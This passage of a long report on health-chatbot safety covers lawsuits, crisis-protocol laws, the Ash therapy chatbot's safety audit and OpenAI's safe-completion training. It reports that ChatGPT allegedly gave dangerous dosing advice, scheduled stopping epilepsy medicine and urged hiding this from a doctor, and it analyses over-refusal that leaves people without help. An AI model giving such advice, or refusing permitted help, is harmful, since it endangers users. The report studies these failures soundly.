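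Harm reduction workers disagree about whether those answers should have included amounts. Phoenix Mohawk Kellye, an educator Virdi also interviewed, thinks it is a misconception that harm reduction workers can safely give dosing advice. Jeremy Prillwitz, the San Francisco counsellor whose AI tool refused to discuss GHB, does talk about amounts. Brenda Curtis, who co-wrote the study of drug questions from Reddit, wants AI systems to have clear limits on advice about detox and medicines, and a reliable way to pass people in acute danger to a human, according to Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans*.

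The two lessons are compatible because the same type of reply would have improved both conversations. In the first, ChatGPT could have declined to give an amount but listed the signs of an overdose, the kinds of drugs not to mix and what to do in an emergency. On the last night, it could have declined to give an amount, explained that nausea might itself be a sign of trouble and told Nelson to call poison control. Nobody can know whether this would have changed what he did.

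The parents want the court to order something closer to the 2023 reply. According to PPC Land, they ask for hard-coded refusals to questions about illicit drugs, automatic endings to conversations during medical crises, and comprehensive safety warnings. They also want OpenAI to pause its health product until independent experts certify it. The refusals might not have covered Nelson's first question, because the drug was sold openly. Ending the conversation during his earlier overdose would have prevented ten hours of worsening advice, but it would have helped only if the last message told the friend exactly whom to call.

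### Lawsuits over other kinds of advice

Most of the newer lawsuits over health advice don't involve recreational drugs. The parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. *“华人女工程师癫痫离世”背后* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 新周刊 (New Weekly), describes the case. Wan had had epilepsy for about 17 years and believed that her medicines slowed her thinking and speech. After Amazon laid her off, she needed to pass job interviews in English to stay in the United States. She asked ChatGPT how to come off the medicine that controlled her seizures. She died in February 2026, aged 31.

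The medical examiner found that Wan died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The autopsy found her medicine at about a fifth of the lowest concentration at which it normally works. Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a timetable for stopping the medicine, kept reassuring her although she expressed concern at least 158 times, and advised her not to mention the plan to her family doctor. The date it set for her last dose was allegedly the day she died. In some earlier conversations, ChatGPT had encouraged her to see professionals and trust her doctors. Her epilepsy specialist said that he would never have considered taking her off the medicine.

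The legal claim, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, is that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. Others make similar claims:

- David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington State, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, gave him doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He ended up in hospital with mental health problems, as CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports.
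- Scott Winters, a pastor, says that for six weeks ChatGPT attributed the symptoms of a blood clot in his lungs to something else. Tech Justice Law announced his suit too.

A stricter self-harm or drug filter would probably have done little for Wan or Winters. A question about reducing an epilepsy medicine looks like any other prescription question, and a description of breathlessness contains no alarming words. If OpenAI tightened its generic filters in response to these suits, it could block more psychiatric notes and overdose questions without preventing the harm the suits describe.

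States have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the eight states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable, and allege that it can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage users to harm themselves or others. They want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT operates. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI responded that it has industry-leading protections for young users and that no system can be perfect.

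In these suits, the states argue under consumer protection law that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and didn't adequately disclose known risks. In principle, a company could address part of that complaint by describing the risks honestly instead of blocking more content. But large sums are at stake. The suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

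It is uncertain whether OpenAI will lose. Vincent Joralemon, who directs a life sciences law centre at Berkeley, told SFGATE in January that nobody had yet won a clean victory against an AI company for harming its customers, though courts were increasingly willing to treat AI systems as products. Kimberly Chew, a lawyer Virdi interviewed, lists the likely defences: the company couldn't have foreseen the use, it gave adequate warnings, the user accepted the risk, or something else caused the harm. Nelson's toxicology report could support the last defence. A California law in force since January 2026 stops companies from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

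### What the crisis-protocol laws require

California's SB 243, which also took effect in January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and they must publish its details. The protocol has to include a crisis referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

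New York's law, in force since November 2025, similarly requires companion services to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. The state attorney general enforces it. Washington and Oregon passed crisis-protocol laws in 2026.

A wrongful refusal is not a harm under either the California or the New York law. A Californian whose chatbot cut them off without giving a helpline number might have a claim, but only for the missing number. If the chatbot gave the number, the operator would have complied, even if the person was not suicidal and wanted to talk about self-injury, or was too afraid of the police to call.

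California's reporting rules also favor stricter filters. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and describe their protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal thoughts or actions. A high number of referrals could mean many users were in danger or that the detector was oversensitive. The state won't learn from that number how many people contacted a helpline, or how many left because the chatbot wouldn't talk to them.

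The laws probably don't apply to a tool that turns a psychiatrist's dictation into notes, because it doesn't act as a companion. They are much more likely to apply to a therapy chatbot that remembers its users.

### Paying for one kind of error

Lawsuits bring harmful answers to light more easily than harmful refusals. A bad answer leaves a transcript that a lawyer can show to a jury. If an assistant refuses to answer and the person guesses and dies, the transcript contains only the refusal, and the family may never connect it to the death.

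This imbalance could lower the threshold for blocking well below the 4.8% that applies when a wrong answer does 20 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Suppose the company's losses reflect all the harm from wrong answers but only a tenth of the harm from wrong refusals, mostly through annoyed customers. Its threshold falls to 0.1/20.1, or about 0.5%, so it would block a question that 99 in 100 people ask harmlessly. If its losses reflected only a fiftieth of the harm from wrong refusals, the threshold would be just under 0.1%, and it would block the overdose question even in the hypothetical tool for verified clinicians.

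The opposite imbalance is just as bad. If a company paid the full cost of wrong refusals but only a twentieth of the cost of wrong answers, its threshold would be 50%, and it would answer questions it should block. Nelson's parents believe something like this happened, because OpenAI gained from keeping their son talking and paid nothing when the advice was bad. Some liability for answers is therefore necessary. The difficulty is making companies pay for bad refusals too, which neither the lawsuits nor the California and New York laws do.

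### The doctor's standard

One proposal is to judge chatbots by what doctors may do. Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon point out in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* (April 2026) that American law criminalises drug transactions but not information about drugs. A doctor who prescribes certain banned drugs faces prosecution, but no federal law stops the same doctor from counselling a patient who uses them. A federal appeals court held in *Conant v. Walters* (2002) that even a doctor's recommendation of marijuana is protected speech. Professional guidelines recommend counselling on safer use, and courts have held that doctors must warn patients about dangerous interactions, including those with illegal drugs.

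Etkin and Joralemon conclude that a blanket refusal to discuss drug interactions is "an abdication" that drives patients to less reliable sources. They would expect chatbots to answer safety questions, refuse requests for help making or obtaining drugs, and refer people to addiction specialists and harm reduction services. They also note that neither California's SB 243 nor its AB 489, which stops AI systems from implying that they hold a medical licence, addresses harm reduction.

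Sorting questions this way wouldn't have been enough for Nelson. His first and last questions were both at least partly attempts to stay safe, but he got a useless reply to the first and a dangerous reply to the last. A standard has to cover the content of the answer as well as the purpose of the question.

A developer that followed Etkin and Joralemon's proposal today would also take on a legal risk that it could avoid by refusing to answer. Etkin and Joralemon acknowledge that chatbots lack the legal immunities that protect poison centres and needle exchange workers. They add that the law on some drugs differs from state to state, and that current models generally can't adjust their advice to the user's location.

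### The pharmacist's duty to warn

Pharmacists may be a closer comparison than doctors, since they answer questions about medicines they usually didn't prescribe. American courts have gradually given them duties that go beyond filling prescriptions accurately, and three rulings would bear on a chatbot:

- *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002): a pharmacy's computer held a record of a customer's allergy and flagged a medicine she had been prescribed, but the pharmacist overrode the alert. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy with such information has a narrow duty to warn the customer or phone the doctor.
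- *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994): the Indiana Supreme Court held that a pharmacist must stop refilling a dangerous prescription when the customer is getting through it unreasonably fast.
- *Cottam v. CVS* (2002): a pharmacy gave a customer a list of side effects that left out a serious one. The highest court in Massachusetts held that a pharmacy that offers what looks like complete information has to make it complete.

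ChatGPT's answer in Nelson's last conversation would have breached these duties, but they would not have required it to stay silent. Nelson had told it what he had taken, so it had enough information to warn him clearly. By adding an amount, it made the danger sound manageable.

The duty in *Happel* came from a fact in the computer and didn't depend on the pharmacist knowing the customer personally. A chatbot can hold many such facts about a user. According to Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT's Advice Led to Son's Overdose Death*, the parents allege that ChatGPT had automatically recorded that Nelson had a major drug problem. Wan exchanged more than 270,000 messages with ChatGPT in three years and had shown it a prescription and a reply from her doctor, which gave it more information than most pharmacists have about any customer.

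The comparison is much weaker when the user is a stranger. In November 2023 Nelson had named one drug, and ChatGPT had no record of any allergies, other medicines or pattern of use to check it against. A pharmacist also knows what is in the packet and can phone the prescribing doctor, whereas a chatbot has only the user's word for what the substance is, and the user may be wrong.

Even a long record can mislead. When the friend typed from Nelson's account, the message happened to be about Nelson, but a memory system could mistake a nurse who asked about patients' overdoses every week for a heavy drug user. If a *Hooks*-style duty then required the chatbot to become stricter, the nurse would lose access for doing the job. People who use drugs may also value a chatbot because it keeps no record of them, and a company could avoid the duty by keeping no memory at all.

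The three rulings have different implications for refusals. *Cottam* applies to a pharmacy that has chosen to give information, so a cautious company might decide to give none. But *Happel* sets a rare legal standard under which silence could be a breach, and a refusal could therefore count as a harm. If a user said that they had taken one drug and asked about adding another that would be dangerous, replying only "I can't help with that" would withhold the warning the court required.

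A duty to warn would still not prevent most over-blocking. A chatbot could satisfy *Happel* by giving the warning and refusing everything else, and a doctor whose notes kept disappearing would have no claim. The chatbot's first refusal to help Nelson wouldn't have broken the rule either, because he hadn't yet disclosed anything to warn him about. The duty fits best where a service holds verified records, such as a patient app linked to a hospital's list of prescriptions and allergies. The app's operator would already have the dangerous interaction on file, much as the pharmacy in *Happel* did.

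## Ash: a safety system built for a therapy chatbot

A company worried about lawsuits can tighten a generic filter or build a safety system for its own users' conversations. Slingshot AI, a New York company, built one for Ash, its mental health support chatbot. *Beyond Simulations* describes the system and tests it, partly on 20,000 real conversations. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot, and the company helped fund the research of a fifth, Matteo Malgaroli of New York University. Slingshot keeps the transcripts and the safety system's code private, so outsiders can't repeat the audit.

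### Two detectors and a banner

Ash has two ways of detecting a risk of suicide or self-injury. One is the language model that writes the replies. Slingshot trained it on anonymised psychotherapy data and then on examples labelled by experts. When the model detects a high enough risk, it includes the 988 Lifeline or a local equivalent in its reply.

The other is a separate classifier that checks the user's messages without access to the model's replies. A fast program first flags anything that might be relevant, then a slower language model checks the flagged messages to weed out false alarms. If this second check confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and direct routes to human support. The system also monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five more exchanges, or until the session ends.

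The conversation continues throughout. The banner doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so a user who mentions suicidal thoughts from years ago may see it while Ash keeps discussing them normally.

Using two detectors helps because they make different mistakes. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and for levels of danger. When the user wrote only in the code, the classifier missed it, but the model recognised the code and gave crisis resources.

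### What the harm scores count

The paper's most striking figures come from 30 prompts written by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Ten concern suicide and self-harm, ten eating disorders and ten substance use. The researchers ran each prompt 100 times on each model and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as harmful or not.

| Model | Suicide and self-harm | Eating disorders | Substance use |
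|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.4% | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.0% | 54.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5 | 12.0% | 18.0% | 31.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 40.1% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 35.1% | 4.1% |

For these results, the researchers tested Ash's language model alone, without the classifier or the banner. They also tested the other models without operator instructions, though any company building a therapy chatbot on GPT-5.2 would surely write some.

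Ash's rate for suicide and self-harm rose from 0.4% to 10.0% when the researchers followed each prompt with a claim that the request had an innocent purpose. That was about the same as Gemini's 10.5%, while GPT-5.2's rate fell to 23.0%. Each subject had only ten prompts, so a single prompt that always goes wrong is enough to produce a rate of 10%.

GPT-4o had instructions to label an answer harmful if it gave information that could enable self-harm, suicide, an eating disorder or illegal drug abuse, or if it made any of these seem positive or normal. Including a warning didn't change the label. By this definition, some of Drugbot's advice would probably count as harmful, because information on taking a drug more safely can also help someone take it. GPT-5.2's 45.0% on substance use may therefore include both reckless answers and ones a harm reduction worker would approve of.

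A plain refusal can hardly ever count as harmful, so a chatbot that replied to all 30 prompts with only a helpline number would score 0% and beat Ash. The gap on self-harm prompts still matters, because the campaign group's prompts test for dangerous content, which a therapy chatbot should decline to provide. But the test can't distinguish a chatbot that declines and then helps from one that only declines.

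### Advice, but few facts

The researchers also gave Ash the 30 suicide questions that McBain's panel of clinicians had rated for risk. The table shows how often three of the models answered directly.

| Clinicians' rating | Ash | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low risk | 5.3% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Low risk | 26.6% | 92.4% | 64.6% |
| Medium risk | 18.3% | 66.1% | 12.8% |
| High risk | 0% | 56.2% | 0% |
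| Very high risk | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

Ash almost never answered the most dangerous questions, but it also answered very-low-risk questions less often than medium-risk ones. This is because it mostly answered questions about what to do about suicidal thoughts, either the user's own or someone else's. It answered the three questions on this topic directly 85% to 93% of the time, and they account for 268 of its 338 direct answers. It answered the six questions about statistics, warning signs and policy only 7% of the time, and questions about methods or how to obtain the means once in 1,900 attempts.

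ChatGPT did roughly the opposite in 2024, when it answered questions about statistics and lethality but tended to deflect requests for help. Ash's priorities are better for a therapy app, where a question about suicide statistics may be a hesitant way of raising the subject. In the paper's example of an indirect reply, the chatbot asks what prompted the question. But a user who wants a fact gets little from such a reply. Ash directly answered only 25% of requests for good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, compared with 84% for GPT-5.2, though some of Ash's other replies may have included a helpline.

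The researchers later changed their interpretation of these results. The first version of *Beyond Simulations*, from January 2026, said that Ash adjusted its directness to the level of risk more appropriately than the other models. Its abstract included the rates of direct answers in a range for "harmful content", so advice to somebody worried about a friend would have counted against a chatbot. The later version no longer does this, and acknowledges that directness isn't in itself a measure of safety. It says that Ash's lack of directness on low-risk questions could be good calibration, a conservative policy or indiscriminate avoidance. The pattern across questions looks most like a policy of giving advice and withholding facts. As the paper suggests, clinicians would have to grade the replies to determine how much help users lose.

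### An audit of 20,000 conversations

The audit is stronger evidence because it covers the whole system and real users. The researchers took 10,000 random conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December, all from people who had agreed to share their data for research. An AI judge assessed each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. If the judge flagged a conversation that Ash's classifier had not, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement.

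| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, caught by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed by psychologists | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, but no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The researchers made the rule stricter in December because the first version had sent the psychologists more false alarms than they could handle. Over both months, 264 of the 344 conversations the psychologists read contained no suicidal thoughts or self-injury.

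Ash's classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, but the language model gave crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved self-injury rather than suicide. One user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the session. Another promised to contact somebody but didn't get a helpline number. In the third case, Ash calmed the user without mentioning a helpline, and the user later wrote that the urge to self-injure had gone. The January version called these three "edge cases" rather than true misses, while the later version counts them as failures. The third case is an odd one to count as a failure, because the conversation may have helped the user more than a helpline number would have.

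The paper reports a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 conversations the judge flagged. But it defines the rate as the share of confirmed cases in which the user got no crisis resources, and psychologists didn't review the 456 conversations that Ash's classifier had caught. By that definition, the rate is between 0.6% (three in 536), if all 456 were genuine, and 3.8% (three in 80), if none were. Even if all 456 were genuine, the classifier alone missed 80 of 536 cases, about 15%, so the system relies heavily on the model's own judgement.

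The judge could also have missed cases, so clinicians read 600 random conversations without seeing the judge's or the classifier's results. They found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six (1%). The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources in each. Five of the judge's 11 flags were on harmless conversations.

From this sample, the researchers estimate that Ash fails to give crisis resources to someone at risk in at most 0.5% of all conversations. This figure offers limited reassurance because only about 1% of conversations contained any risk, and six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%.

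The five false flags came from the audit's judge, which users never encounter. *Beyond Simulations* does not report how often Ash's own classifier shows the banner to people who are not at risk. A clinic deciding whether to recommend Ash would need that rate as well as the miss rate.

The results also depend on the definition of risk. The judge's instructions describe false alarms as "deeply harmful" because they damage trust and make people feel misunderstood. Under these instructions, the judge should usually not flag a user who has passive thoughts of death but explicitly denies any intention to act and is seeking help. This would prevent many false alarms. But some people hide a plan out of shame or fear, as NHS England warns, and if they deny any intention to act, they might not be counted as misses.

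### Why most alarms can be false

In the example of the Oxford model for psychiatric notes, most flags were false, and the problem gets worse as danger gets rarer. In an invented set of 100,000 messages, 1% show acute risk. The detector catches 95% of those 1,000 messages and wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,000. That makes 950 true flags and 4,950 false ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is:

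precision = true flags / all flags = 950 / 5,900 = 16%

Catching the 50 missed messages would raise precision only to 17%. Reducing the false-flag rate from 5% to 0.5% instead leaves 495 false flags and raises precision to 66%. But in a service where only 0.1% of messages show acute risk, the improved detector's precision falls back to 16%. A company therefore can't expect a precision figure from a crisis line to hold in a general wellness app.

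False flags also add up over a conversation, so a detector that seems accurate on individual messages can still interrupt a lot of people. If each harmless message had an independent 5% chance of a false flag, 58% of harmless conversations with 17 user messages would get at least one. At a 0.5% chance, 8% would. Real false flags probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both percentages.

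### Classifiers trained for mental health

The first invented detector resembles MindGuard, a set of classifiers that the health technology company Sword Health built for mental health chatbots. In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) compared these with general-purpose classifiers on 67 conversations in which psychologists played patients. Three other psychologists labelled each of the 1,134 user messages as safe, a self-harm risk or a risk to others. About 42 messages (3.7%) were unsafe.

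The table shows how many safe messages each classifier wrongly flags when set to catch 95% of the unsafe ones. The precision follows from these rates and the 3.7%.

| Classifier | Safe messages wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 5.4% | 40% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8.8% | 29% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 13.3% | 22% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 25.7% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.9% | 4% |

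The comparison with Qwen3Guard is the most informative, because MindGuard 8B is the same model with extra training on about 5,800 messages from simulated therapy conversations. MindGuard's false-flag rate is almost four fifths lower. Part of the difference may come from how harm was defined, since Qwen3Guard used its own categories. Llama Guard 3 8B, which was given Sword Health's categories in its instructions, came much closer to MindGuard without extra training.

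The gap between 5.4% and 8.8% could easily change in a larger test, because catching 95% of about 42 messages means missing only two. Sword Health also wrote the definitions, trained MindGuard to follow them and ran the comparison.

General-purpose classifiers can do well on other medical text. In a test by Li and colleagues, Google's ShieldGemma wrongly blocked 1.3% of harmless clinical questions and Llama Guard 3 1B blocked 6.4%, while both stopped more than 98% of dangerous medical queries. Llama Guard 3 1B did far worse on the therapy conversations, partly because the researchers had set it to be very sensitive. Therapy is also full of sadness, trauma and metaphors about death, which are rarer in questions about medicines.

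Indirect and less extreme risks are harder to detect. In *MHDash* (2026), several GPT and Llama models caught every severe case but missed many moderate ones. Mila, a Canadian AI institute, has released an open classifier that detects text assisting suicide. According to ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail*, it scored almost perfectly on 1,200 synthetic examples but caught only about 89% of a smaller handwritten set of indirect and coded ones.

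A second check can remove many false flags, as it is meant to do in Ash. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Sword Health system in which a reasoning model re-examines each flagged message for metaphor, exaggeration or events in the past. In their test on a public collection of single prompts, this cut the false-flag rate from 10.0% to 1.6%, while the share of risky prompts caught barely changed, from 88.8% to 87.7%. At those rates, if 1% of messages were risky, the share of flagged messages that were actually risky would rise from 8% to 36%. The second check can't recover risky messages the classifier missed, because it examines only flagged messages.

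### What a flag should do

The harm from the 4,950 false flags in the invented example depends on what the system does after a flag. If a flag ends the conversation, the system cuts off 4,950 harmless conversations and 950 with people in danger. If a flag adds a helpline message, 4,950 people see a message they don't need but can keep talking. If each flag brings in a counsellor for 15 minutes, the 5,900 flags take 1,475 hours, or about 184 eight-hour shifts. The detector with fewer false flags would need about 45 shifts.

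The threshold formula for blocking can be applied to each action. Suppose that showing an unnecessary helpline message does 1% as much harm as missing a crisis, and that needlessly ending a conversation does 20% as much. Showing the message is then worthwhile when the chance of real danger is above about 1%, and ending the conversation when it is above about 17%. Flags with a precision of 16% are well above the threshold for the message but just short of the one for ending the conversation.

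That calculation also assumes that ending the conversation protects people in danger, which is doubtful. Farinhas and colleagues point out that a coding assistant can safely refuse to write malicious code, but a mental health chatbot that disengages may cut someone off from support. Sword Health sells a product built on this view, but users' accounts in the refusal studies support the view.

Developers have designed their systems to respond in quite different ways. The AI companion from SonderMind (2026), an American mental health company, has three levels of response: it can let the conversation continue, show resources and continue, or, in high-risk situations, block the reply and show a fixed message. SonderMind calls needless interruptions "door-slam" responses. When a disclosure doesn't involve an active crisis, the middle level lets the system respond to it without ending the conversation.

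Safespace, a chatbot for university students, is stricter. When it detects suicidal thoughts or self-harm, it suspends the model's replies and shows an emergency message written with university counsellors, according to *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* (Pinna, Galletta and colleagues, 2026). The message lists crisis services and their hours, which matter because the 20 students in the study used the chatbot mostly between 10 pm and 9 am.

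The therapy chatbot Woebot also kept risky messages away from its language model. In the trial reported in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025), a classifier looked for clear intent to harm oneself or others, or for recent action. When it found either, the app offered a list of helplines. Messages it did not flag could still reach Azure's general-purpose filter, which Woebot used as an extra layer. A user who described old suicidal thoughts might therefore pass Woebot's classifier but set off Azure's filter, so a company that adds its own classifier still has to adjust the supplier's filter.

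Neither study could show how people in crisis react to these measures. The Safespace study excluded students who reported any thoughts of self-harm on a questionnaire, and the Woebot study excluded people who had a suicidal plan or intent, or had attempted suicide in the past year.

Sword Health's newer system uses a flag to change the model's next reply. Once the second check confirms the risk, the system gives the model a protocol for self-harm or harm to others, which covers crisis resources and how to keep the conversation supportive. If the signs are ambiguous, the protocol instructs the model to ask the user what they mean before escalating, as users and professionals wanted in the study by Tang and colleagues.

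Areias and colleagues tested the safety system in 662 simulated conversations. Five psychologists rated the responses to risk without knowing whether the system was on. With it on, the estimated chance of a proper response rose from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, and from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat. Qwen's chance of overreacting rose slightly, from 6.5% to 8.1%. The psychologists' ratings of rapport improved for Qwen and didn't change significantly for GPT-5-chat.

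The system still wrongly flagged 15% of the safe conversations. About three quarters of the test conversations contained risk, so these false alarms made up only a small share of its flags. If only 1% of conversations contained risk and the system performed as it did in the test, about 6% of its flags would be right. That would be unacceptable if each flag ended a conversation, but most of the people flagged by mistake would get a careful question or a helpline number they didn't need, and could then go on talking.

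## OpenAI's move from refusal to safe completion

Sword Health's system changes the model's next reply after a flag, whereas OpenAI has tried to train its models to give the safe part of an answer without one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5.

### Judging the answer instead of the question

OpenAI trained its earlier models to answer harmless requests fully and refuse harmful ones, so the models had to infer the user's intent, often from very little evidence. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. o3 gave the details when the request read like an engineering problem but refused in one sentence when the wording was blunter.

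A simplified reward shows why. Suppose a model in training earns one point for refusing a request labelled harmful or answering one labelled harmless, and nothing otherwise. If it estimates a 49% chance that a request is labelled harmful, answering earns 0.51 points on average and refusing earns 0.49, so it answers in full. At 51%, it refuses outright. A slight change of wording can therefore switch the model from a full answer to a refusal, and a partial answer never earns more than the better of the two.

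In the new method, one grader scores how well the answer follows OpenAI's safety policy (s) and another scores how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is:

r = h × s

An answer can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering useful alternatives or a clear reason for declining. The table gives invented scores for three replies to a question about a dangerous amount of medicine, with the average of the two scores for comparison.

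| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Safety × helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Full answer | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Safe completion | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

If OpenAI averaged the scores for helpfulness and safety, a bare refusal would get more than half marks despite giving almost no help, and a helpful but completely unsafe answer would get half. OpenAI multiplies the scores instead, so an answer that gets zero for safety gets zero overall.

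The formula can still reward a slightly unsafe answer more than a safe completion. If a reply with one risky detail scored 0.85 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, its reward would be about 0.77, higher than the safe completion's 0.70. The safe completion would score higher only if the grader gave the risky reply a safety score below about 0.78. When a question is about overdoses, a single detail may make the answer dangerous, so which answer gets the higher reward depends heavily on how harshly the grader marks that detail.

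Before this stage, the model learns from worked examples. A reasoning model receives a request along with the safety policy, chooses among a direct answer, a safe completion and a refusal that suggests alternatives, and writes the reply. Another model filters out unsafe replies. OpenAI then removes the policy text from the remaining examples and trains the new model on them, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

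OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal behaviour. It used to refuse requests for advice or instructions, but now considers whether the answer would make the harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work. If the user states a clear intention to do harm, the model should withhold even information it could otherwise give.

That last rule makes sense for someone who says they want to blow up a building. If a model applied it to someone who says they want to hurt themselves, it would withdraw just when the person had disclosed the danger. OpenAI wrote the rule for illegal behaviour and worked on distress separately. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, and the update reduced replies that fell short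 of OpenAI's standards by 65% to 80%. This is a relative reduction, so a 70% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of replies to 3% or from 1% to 0.3%.

### What the tests covered

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in whether their safety training taught them to refuse or to give safe completions. The researchers gave both versions about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, collected four answers to each prompt and had AI models grade the answers. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, but this comparison was less controlled because the models differ in many other ways.

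When the user's intent was unclear, the safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe answers than the version trained to refuse. On clearly malicious prompts, the two were about equally safe overall, although the safe-completion version did slightly worse on those about illegal behaviour. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by nine percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by ten on malicious ones.

The safe-completion version's helpfulness score rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1, and a reply with only safety education or general advice on well-being scores 2. A model can therefore gain a point by replacing a bare refusal with general advice, though some of the users Tang and colleagues interviewed would have called both replies refusals. OpenAI's researchers didn't ask the people who had written the prompts what they thought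 of the replies.

OpenAI asked human reviewers to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, without showing them its policy. The reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusing version's. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusing version more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 beat o3 by a similar margin.

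GPT-5's mistakes were also milder. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

In the main test, 67% of the prompts were about illegal behaviour, 14% hate, 10% sensitive information and 9% sexual content. Neither self-harm nor health care had its own category. The illegal behaviour prompts may have included questions about illegal drugs, but the paper gives no separate result for them.

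The results may not carry over to questions about doses. In biology, the dangerous part of an answer is often a long procedure, and a model can describe the general idea while omitting the steps. In an answer about an overdose, the dangerous part may be a single number that a nurse needs, and a model can't convey that number in general terms.

### A relative's question about a painkiller

Suppose someone writes that their mother keeps a common painkiller at home, and asks what amount would be dangerous.

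If the assistant only apologises and declines, the relative doesn't learn whom to call. That could be disastrous if the mother has already taken too much but still feels well.

A full answer would state the amount. A worried relative might find this useful, but so would someone planning an overdose. It could also falsely reassure the relative, because the danger depends on more than the amount.

A safe completion could start by asking whether anyone has taken more than the packet allows. The relative may not write back, so the same message should tell them what to do if the answer is yes: phone their country's poison service now, even if the person feels fine, and call an ambulance if the person has collapsed or can't be woken. It could then explain the warning on the packet. The daily limit covers every product with the same ingredient, including many cold remedies, and people often exceed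 it because they don't realise this. Finally, it could ask whether the relative is worried that their mother might take the tablets on purpose. If so, it can suggest asking her directly, moving the tablets out of reach and calling a crisis line.

The assistant should also say that it has left out the amount, and that the poison service can work out the risk for a particular person. Otherwise the relative may feel dismissed or assume that the assistant didn't understand the question.

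The first section's invented figures allow a rough comparison. For 1,000 users of the consumer chatbot, 50 of whom would do harm, answering everyone cost 1,000 and refusing everyone cost 950. Suppose a safe completion costs each harmless user 0.3, because they still don't have the amount, and does only 5% of the harm of a full answer, or 1 instead of 20. The total is then:

950 × 0.3 + 50 × 1 = 335

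Partial answers can still help someone do harm, but on these figures a safe completion would have to do about two thirds as much harm as a full answer before refusing everyone became the less harmful policy. The objection is stronger for long conversations, where a person could ask ten questions, get a harmless part of the answer each time and put the parts together. Yuan and colleagues scored only the last reply in each conversation, so their results provide little evidence about this risk. A health assistant also needs to check the whole conversation.

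*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more cautious method, which keeps the model's decision to refuse but steers the refusal towards an explanation and constructive alternatives. This would suit operators who don't trust their model to judge how much detail is safe, though more users would go without an answer.

Safe completions would be a mistake for the tool that admits only verified clinicians. The loss would be about 301 per 1,000 questions, compared with 20 for full answers. A hospital pharmacist who asks about a toxic amount needs more than the information on the packet.

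### Rules that a hospital can write itself

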